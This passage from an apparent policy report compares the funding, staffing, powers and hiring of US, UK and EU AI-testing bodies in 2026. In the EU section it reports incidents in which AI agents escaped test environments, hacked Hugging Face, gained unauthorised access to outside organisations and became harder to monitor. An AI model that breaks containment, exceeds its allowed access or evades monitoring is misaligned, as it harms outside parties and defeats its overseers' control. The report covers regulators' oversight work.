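Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, while an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says about eight times. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted. Both ratios imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year, which is five to six times the centre's funding with the loan ($15 million) and eight to nine times its funding without it ($10 million). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says roughly ten times, which suggests that it uses a higher British figure as well as the lower American one.

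The fairer ratio for fiscal 2026 is almost six, because the centre had the loan to spend that year. For fiscal 2027 the higher ratios are fairer, unless Congress has raised the appropriation. The £120 million that Britain announced in October could widen the gap further.

The British institute has a little over three times as many staff as the American centre, a smaller gap than the one in money. Britain therefore spends more per employee, even though American federal salaries for such work are higher. Much of the extra money presumably goes on computing and outside research.

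The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on such a centre if it spent the same share of its total government budget as Britain does. But testing a model costs about the same for a large country as for a small one, so there is no reason for the budget to grow in proportion to the government.

### How the Institute for Progress reached $84 million

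The institute's own estimate of what the centre needs is much lower, at $84 million a year. Its researchers started with the tasks in Lutnick's statement and in the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025. They then estimated how many people each task would take, after talking to organisations that evaluate AI and comparing their figures with staffing at similar bodies.

The cost of one person starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Employers also pay for pensions, buildings and administration. NIST's internal running costs come to 1.78 times its salaries, so the institute multiplies by 1.8, which gives about $351,000 per employee. Dividing its published cost for each group of tasks by that figure gives almost exact whole numbers of staff:

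| Task | Yearly cost | Staff implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, work on international standards and with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The centre would also need managers and support staff, at a ratio of one for every six to ten specialists. The institute then adds 10% for other overheads. On top of the resulting sum it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With 25 support staff, the calculation is:

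173 people × $351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $79 million

With 15 support staff, the total is about $74 million. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, more than the stated ratios imply. The institute's published total of "up to" $84 million therefore probably includes a larger allowance for support.

Headcount affects the cost most. Each extra employee adds about $456,000, including overheads, contracts and computing. Nearly half of the 148 staff would develop tests and standards. The institute expects the tests to last for many years, so the staff who build them could then move to other work. That looks optimistic, given how fast models improve. The institute also says that research on backdoors could occupy far more people than it has allowed for. On the other hand, agencies that already know about chemical or nuclear weapons could do part of the work.

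The multiplier of 1.8 affects the total nearly as much. At 1.5, the total would fall to $70 million. NIST's ratio may be too high for people who mostly need a desk and a connection to a data centre, because NIST also runs physical laboratories that are expensive to maintain.

The institute's salary figure may be too low. It applies the same figure to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If the centre paid the 109 people who build and run tests $350,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range for safety researchers in San Francisco, it would cost another $17 million a year before overheads and break the legal limits on federal pay.

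The $5 million to $6 million allowance for computing is the least convincing part of the estimate, because it is a percentage of the payroll and does not depend on how many models the centre tests or how thoroughly. Britain's institute found that Claude Mythos Preview kept improving at hacking as it got more computing power, so testing such a model thoroughly could be expensive. Still, doubling the allowance would add less to the total than hiring 15 more people.

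The result is close to what Britain spends. This is some reassurance, but less than it seems, because the researchers compared their staffing with that of the British institute, among other bodies.

### What $26 million would buy

The Institute for Progress also priced a limited version of the centre at $26 million. At the same cost per head, that would pay for about 57 people, nearly twice the present staff. They could run the core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, hacking, Chinese propaganda and backdoors. They could also write basic standards, do some research on how other countries use AI, send a small team to international standards bodies and meet industry twice a year.

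This version of the centre could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad. It would not add AI incidents to industry's emergency-response standards or help companies protect their technology from theft. The government would have a fair idea of what a new model could do, but the centre could give companies and other agencies only limited help to prepare for it.

The administration's request for $27 million almost matches this minimum. But officials prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks. Weeks after Mythos's release, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to the model.

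The government could find some money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests moving funds within NIST, where managers have discretion over about 70% of the main research account, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Moving funds within NIST would become harder if Congress accepted the proposed cuts to that account. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. The institute also supports a bill to create a charitable foundation for NIST, through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and partnerships. The foundation would need strict rules about gifts from companies whose models the centre tests.

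### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Other lab researchers considering a government job could conclude that their current employer might later count against them.

Chris Fall took over as director and left after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his resignation became official on 20 July. The centre has had no permanent director since. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, is also its acting director. The Senate confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, to the NIST post in May.

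### The halt to publication

In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

An executive order of 2 June had meanwhile given an important part of the work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

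There is a case for withholding work that could help attackers, as Britain's institute does, but a general halt to publication also covers reports that would help defenders. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised this objection in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the centre work with the agency and publish "to the extent possible", citing the DeepSeek evaluations as an example of findings that helped American companies (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026). By August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

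The halt also weakens the centre. A body without legal powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing a bad result, and good published work helps it to recruit researchers and justify its budget. DualChem appeared in October, but Scale AI published it, and it is a test with results for a range of models rather than a government assessment of a single model.

### The Mythos decision

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer reports that the centre played only a marginal part in the decision, though it should have been central, since it belongs to the same department and employs some of the government's best AI testers. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly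 briefed on its abilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the president's former AI adviser, David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Test results alone could not have settled the question, which also involved trade and relations with a major company, but it is a problem that nobody had to consider the results. To stop a model, the government used an export law written for another purpose. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who wants to require a guaranteed way of shutting AI systems down, says the department used the law "awkwardly".

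The centre also seems to have had less effect on the companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by the American centre. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the centre may have reported problems privately while it was under orders not to publish.

### The Super Intelligence Force

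In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and Wiles. The Force has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

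In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The AP report does not identify the office or establish whether it can change the centre's findings.

Supporters of the arrangement say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports their case, because the people with influence over it were in the White House and the centre's director was not among them. Kupor's position could also help, since the personnel office oversees federal pay and hiring rules.

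Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress a finding to please the industry, and the removal of Burns and the halt to publication give them some reason for this. Companies might also share less with the centre's testers if it came to answer to the Force, for fear that the information would reach an investigator. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

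Britain's experience suggests that working closely with political leaders need not stop a testing body from publishing criticism. Britain's institute kept publishing unflattering results about leading models while Jade Leung, one of its leaders, was also advising the prime minister. Whether the US centre publishes its findings may therefore matter more than whom it reports to. Outsiders currently cannot see whether a minister or president has ignored the centre's findings, but they could if it were able to publish them on a fixed timetable.

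### A basis in law, and a new home

Congress has never set out the centre's duties in law, so a commerce secretary can change its name and tasks with a press release. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current duties into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The act might also help the centre recruit specialists, who would know that their employer was likely to survive a change of president.

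A statute establishing the centre would not by itself have prevented the events of 2026. A president can usually remove a director who has no fixed term, and a centre established by law may still have no right to publish. Congress would also have to protect the director from removal and require the centre to publish.

The same bill orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either move to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, State has expertise in diplomacy, and War has expertise in military uses of AI. Another reason to move is the condition of NIST's offices,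 which are "crumbling" according to reports repeated by the Federation of American Scientists.

The case for keeping the centre at NIST is that companies trust NIST, which has worked with American industry for more than a century and has no power to punish anyone. The centre can also draw on NIST's other laboratories. Moving to a security department would probably make the centre's work more secret and might put off researchers who want to publish. It would also distract the small staff for a year or more. A move within Commerce would avoid most of these problems, but it would leave the centre under the department whose secretary had less say in the Mythos decision.

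### The three proposals of December 2026

In early December, members of Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI before them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) welcome all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and explain how they differ.

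| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards |

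The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by Obernolte and Trahan. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gave the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model, even one used only internally. It also barred states from passing certain new AI laws. The revised version does not, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that the July bill did little to set up the office that would have to carry it out.

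Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn current practice into law. The administration has already delayed one model's release and used export controls to withdraw others, although it has no general power to license models. The bill would routinely require companies to get approval.

The SAFE AI Act would change the centre most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or to keep a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,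 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

These powers would require far more staff than the centre has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar plan for compulsory evaluations would be effective only to the extent that the centre has the people and tools to keep up with every release. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that having the government test their models could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Split equally among five companies, the centre's present staff would provide about six evaluators for each, with nobody left to study Chinese models or write standards. Even the $84 million estimate assumes that the centre works by voluntary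 agreement. A regulator would also need lawyers, investigators and enough engineers to defend its decisions in court.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would move much of the testing, and the cost of staffing it, to independent organisations. The government would still need people who could tell a thorough assessment from a poor one, though probably fewer of them. Even without a law, the Super Intelligence Force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

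The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on their draft in December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the act in the first half of 2027, evaluators might not begin work inside the companies until late 2028. The centre, which has no permanent director, would need to start hiring them well before then.

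## The EU AI Office: a regulator with legal powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and access, whereas the British and American testing bodies see only what companies agree to show them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to keep a model off the EU market and fine its maker. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). To use these powers, the office needs much the same specialists as the British and American bodies, but it must hire them under ordinary EU staff rules.

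### Four powers and the skills they require

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The usual threshold for these models is 10²⁵ computing operations in training.

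The Commission's first power is to request information. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. To write a useful request, officials have to know which records a laboratory keeps, such as test logs or internal failure reports. Lawyers then have to check that the request is within the Commission's powers, and somebody has to chase late replies and compare them with earlier ones.

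The power to evaluate models goes much further than anything Britain's institute has. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how it works. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can ask to query the model through an ordinary software connection, or ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the servers that run the model. Its testers may have any level of access that the company's employees have, and may inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they are testing.

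This takes engineers who can run a very large model and get the best performance from it, and researchers who can interpret its internal workings. It also takes security specialists, since a leak of the weights from a regulator would do serious harm to the company and perhaps to everyone else. These people have to be in place before the evaluation starts, because the decision must describe the access in technical terms, and a vague description would give the company room to argue about what access it had to provide.

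The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In urgent cases it can do this before opening formal proceedings, if it shows a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and has at least initial evidence that the company broke the Act. A specialist in the danger concerned has to judge quickly how serious it is, and an engineer has to say whether a smaller measure, such as a better safeguard, would deal with it.

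Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can study most of the Commission's evidence in full, so the office needs lawyers used to contested cases and engineers who can answer the company's experts. If one of those outside advisers takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be informed.

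### The staff

The Commission planned for 140 staff when the office launched in May 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). By that December the office had about 85, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (Voss, 2024). Voss called the office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people working on the AI rules. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

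That would have made at least 160. But when another member of Parliament asked in 2026 whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, put the total staff at more than 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that more than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

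Virkkunen did not say what share of the whole office's staff is technical. The safety unit's technical majority amounts to at least 21 people, or 15% of the office. The true share is probably higher, because the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in 2024 alone, and other units need engineers too. Britain's institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, out of a total it put at around 250, so the New York Times' later figure of roughly 100 employees may count only technical staff.

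The size of the safety unit, about 40 people, is a better measure of the office's strength against frontier companies than its total staff of 140, because the rest of the office has many other jobs. These include promoting European AI and enforcing rules on chatbots, deepfakes and banned uses of AI when the model's maker also offers the product. In September 2026 eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech business site AI Founders. According to the same article, a team of 36 is likely to spend most of its time following up complaints, because it is too small for systematic checks. The office has set up online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which would suit this approach.

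The Commission hopes to add about 40 contract agents during 2027, all for enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and these may be the same posts. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the recruitment depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it. A regulator funded by a levy on the industry it oversees would depend less on budget negotiations.

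### Contracts and nationality

The EU sorts its contract agents into four function groups, from I to IV (the highest), according to their work and the education it requires. For the 2027 posts, technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists would join group IV, which is for graduate-level work, and paralegals would join group III. The call for applicants does not divide the 40 posts among these four jobs, so it is unclear how many would go to engineers.

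A first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years. The limit keeps the staff's knowledge current but does not suit long investigations, because a specialist who joins at the start may have to look for another job before the company has replied to the preliminary findings.

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, know one EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of a second. Xander Davies, the American who leads the British institute's attacks on models' safeguards, would not qualify without EU citizenship. Most British researchers would not qualify either, although London has one of Europe's largest groups of AI specialists.

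Applicants for jobs at the AI Office register in a database run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and send the AI Office a separate form. The AI Office keeps the form until a suitable post opens. Its officials then choose the best-matched applicants, who may have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

The European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), an advertisement for an assistant in the same office, describes the later steps of hiring. A panel interviews candidates in English and possibly a second EU language. The successful candidate supplies documents proving the claims in the application and has a medical examination, and the Commission sets the grade according to previous experience. Recruits in group III then serve nine months' probation, three-quarters of their first contract. These steps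 are normal for a large public employer, but the process includes nothing like the advance approvals that let Britain's institute skip open competition.

### What a specialist takes home

Staff receive a basic salary and allowances, including ones for living abroad and having a family. They pay tax on their salary to the EU instead of to a national government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave three examples of approximate net pay for technology specialists in the 2024 recruitment round on its website artificialintelligenceact.eu. All three assume that the recruit moves to Brussels from elsewhere and lives with a partner.

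| Experience and family | Net pay per month | Net pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, no children | €4,180 | €50,160 |
| More than five years, no children | €4,670 | €56,040 |
| More than five years, two children under six | €6,170 | €74,040 |

In 2024, an engineer with more than five years' experience and no children took home €4,670 a month, or €56,040 a year. The additional experience added €490 a month, and two small children would have added €1,500. The system is generous to families, but it cannot offer more to someone with rare skills. Yearly adjustments have probably raised these figures since then.

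A researcher earning the £250,000 that Anthropic advertised in London would take home roughly £144,000 after income tax and national insurance, not counting any shares. The experienced engineer without children in Brussels takes home about a third of that. A researcher at the British institute's £145,000 ceiling would take home about £88,000 before pension contributions, still nearly twice the Brussels engineer's pay.

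### Why the office has struggled to hire

People interviewed by Transformer in autumn 2025 gave several explanations for the office's difficulty in hiring. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped shape the Act, said that the salaries were good for almost any other sector but "don't compete" with those in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, said that hiring took so long that candidates accepted other jobs. The article discloses that Uuk's employer donates to Transformer's publisher.

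Nationality further limits whom the office can hire. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that few AI experts had EU citizenship and that many of those who did moved to the United States or to European centres such as London and Paris. The Commission also tries to keep a balance among its 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any rule required this, and attributed it to an unspoken political wish for a mix of perspectives. The office has still attracted some strong people, including recruits from Google and the British institute. But at least two of its staff moved to the British institute, another public employer, during 2025.

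Low pay cannot explain every delay. In November 2024 the office advertised for a lead scientific adviser to direct its work on testing models. The basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or at least €162,000 a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). Applications closed on 13 December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying that AI systems are safe, on 31 July 2026, more than 19 months later and two days before enforcement began. The job required EU citizenship and at least 15 years' professional experience, which must have excluded many people who had trained or tested large models.

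The Commission has since changed its recruitment methods more than its terms of employment. Its 2026 call describes ten kinds of technical specialist, from experts in model-weight security to economists who study competition between AI companies. The new assistant may help organise recruitment. The advertisement for the assistant's post encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them. The citizenship rule and the one-year first contract are the same as in 2024, and pay still depends on grade, experience and family circumstances.

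Under the July regulation, the Commission can also cope with the shortage by appointing outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list for later use, or buy their services under ordinary procurement rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company may object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified. The independence check is sensible, but it could count against some of the most experienced testers, who often learned the work under contract to the companies.

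### The scientific panel

The Commission can also appoint evaluators from its scientific panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts. It named the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and act in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society.

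The Commission accepted at most three people of any one nationality onto the panel and preferred candidates of the underrepresented gender when qualifications were equal. Its web page for the panel links to the members' biographies and declarations of interest but lists no fee for their work.

Panel members, unlike the office's staff, do not need EU citizenship. Thirteen of the 60 come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the founders of modern AI, and Miles Brundage of the United States, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The panel therefore gives the office access to people it could not employ. But panel members have other jobs, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. In early November the list of independent members still included Abate, although he had been the office's scientific adviser since the summer.

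The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it believes a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the threshold for the stricter rules. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it may use its powers to investigate.

These alerts should have mattered most in the year before August 2026, when companies already had to obey the rules but the Commission could not yet enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's warnings during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into the year, and nobody could send an alert before then.

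The panel does not appear to have sent an alert since. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped human control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions advice and questions for companies but no alert. By then an alert would have added little, because the office already knew about the incidents and had the power to investigate them.

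### The first test: AI agents that broke out

In July, just before enforcement began, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The office used its new powers within weeks. In August it ordered leading developers to supply information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen later said these first requests went to the makers of the world's most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they included questions about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

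OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The power to make such requests is the clearest difference so far between the office and a body without legal powers.

The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked in November about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. The questions are well chosen, because asking for every breach could reveal incidents that the companies had not disclosed, and asking about changes gives the office something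 it can check later.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission was preparing to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

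The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (as reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either company's incidents because they happened during tests. The people cited by Bloomberg disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly, even during internal research.

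The exemption covers models before release, so it should protect a company less if the escaped model was already on sale. If the model was an unreleased version of a product, the Commission may have to establish how closely the two were related and whether the company used the same containment for both. Lawyers could not settle these questions without engineers who understand how laboratories train and version models.

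The office seems to have handled the incidents so far with its own staff and the panel, which contributed questions to the requests. The Commission's account mentions no outside contractors. The office would be most likely to need them for evaluating models, and the Commission has not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

Critics want the office to move faster and do more of its own checking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss said after the hacks that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the strictest rules still depend on companies' own declarations. The groups asked for the capacity to verify things like test results and the amount of computing power used.

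The complaint about speed is only partly fair. Several companies released new models in those four months, but that is not long for a regulator that must be able to defend its decisions in court. The point about verification is harder to answer, because the office is still reviewing the companies' own written accounts of what happened, and testing models itself is the power that requires the most specialists. If formal investigations open in December or January, the existing staff will have to start them, because the first of the 40 new contract agents will not arrive before 2027.

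## US federal hiring drives: the 2023–24 talent surge and the Tech Force

Since 2023 the United States has twice tried to recruit technologists across the whole federal government. President Biden's AI talent surge hired about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024. President Trump's Tech Force, announced in December 2025, had put about 500 engineers to work by November 2026. Between the two drives the government pushed out more than 20,000 technologists, and the Tech Force has so far replaced about one in forty of them.

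### The talent surge

Biden ordered the surge in an October 2023 executive order on AI. About two months later, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies two ways to bypass the ordinary hiring process, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). Agencies could use "direct hire" for certain AI-related jobs, which lets them make an offer to any qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants or giving military veterans their usual preference. They could also make temporary appointments under Schedule A, a category of jobs exempt from the normal competition, for people helping to carry out the order.

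*US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), reports that ordinary competitive hiring takes about 100 days and that the surge brought in 250 people. That is about 20 a month for the entire government, and some of them presumably wrote policies or managed projects rather than building anything. Still, the surge was well timed. Technology companies were cutting staff who worked on trust and safety, which involves keeping online services from harming their users, so the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024) recommended investing in people with that experience.

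The government also had the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, employed the fellows and lent them to agencies, taking into account the preferences of both fellows and agencies. The 2024 cohort had 70 fellows.

### The losses of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, led the effort at first. That year 386,826 people left and about 122,000 joined (Rogelberg 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). Only about 17,000 of the departures were formal layoffs.

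The figure of more than 20,000 for technologists comes from Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The IRS, the tax agency, lost at least 2,000 technology staff, about a quarter of the total, to a scheme that paid people for some months after they agreed to resign. That is four times the number the Tech Force has placed across all agencies.

The administration also broke up teams that earlier administrations had built to bring in outside talent. FedScoop reports that it closed 18F, a GSA group that designed and built software for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. It dismissed some of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists on short terms. The Digital Corps announced no new cohort that year because of a hiring freeze.

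Recent hires were especially exposed because federal employees have fewer protections during probation. Many of the surge's recruits had been in their jobs for a year or less when the cuts began, and agencies could remove temporary appointees just by letting their appointments lapse. Max Stier, who heads the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, said that a disproportionate number of young, technically skilled staff had gone. The share of federal workers under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). It is unclear how many of the 250 left.

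By 2026 OPM was recruiting again. According to Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, its methods included job websites for students, single advertisements covering several agencies, and technology recruitment programmes, all of which the Biden administration had used.

### What the Tech Force offers

OPM launched the Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. They would work in teams reporting to agency heads. OPM advertises the programme, tests applicants and lists those who qualify. Agencies hire from these lists and pay the salaries from their existing budgets, because Congress has not given the programme dedicated funding.

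Most recruits would join at grade 13 or 14 and earn about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Euronews (2025), citing OPM's memorandum, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Even $200,000 is only a little over half the lowest salary OpenAI advertised for its Codex researchers.

That pay is still high for a junior federal employee. In June 2026 OPM sent agencies a list of candidates, attached to Kupor (2026), *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*. Every Tech Force post on the list is at grade 14, while the ordinary information technology specialists are at grades 9 to 11. The Tech Force thus pays better by starting young engineers near the top of the normal scale, which needs no new law and no special allowance like the one at Britain's institute. The drawback is that a 27-year-old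 who starts at grade 14 and does well has only one grade left to climb.

About 25 companies joined as partners at the launch, and the number soon rose to around 30. They include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. They provide training and mentors, nominate some of their own employees, and have agreed to consider former Tech Force members for jobs, though Euronews reports that none has firmly committed to hiring them. OPM also wants more than 100 experienced managers from these companies to lead the teams.

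Most Tech Force work is modernising old government computer systems and introducing AI into them. LawAI notes that OPM's list of projects omits testing frontier models, which is the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre. LawAI suggests adding it because the link with national security could attract strong candidates who cannot get such experience elsewhere. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets out how the department takes on fellows, so the centre could in principle use the scheme to add to its small staff.

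### From 35,000 enquiries to 500 engineers

OPM originally wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. LawAI describes a slower timetable, with a pilot group in spring and the full cohort by September. The programme missed both dates. On 17 November, OPM director Scott Kupor said it had "just about 500 engineers" at work (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stage reached | People |
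|---|---|---|
| January | Had expressed interest | Over 35,000 |
| March | Had applied | Just under 10,000 |
| May | Had been hired | About 200 |
| May | In post | 10 |
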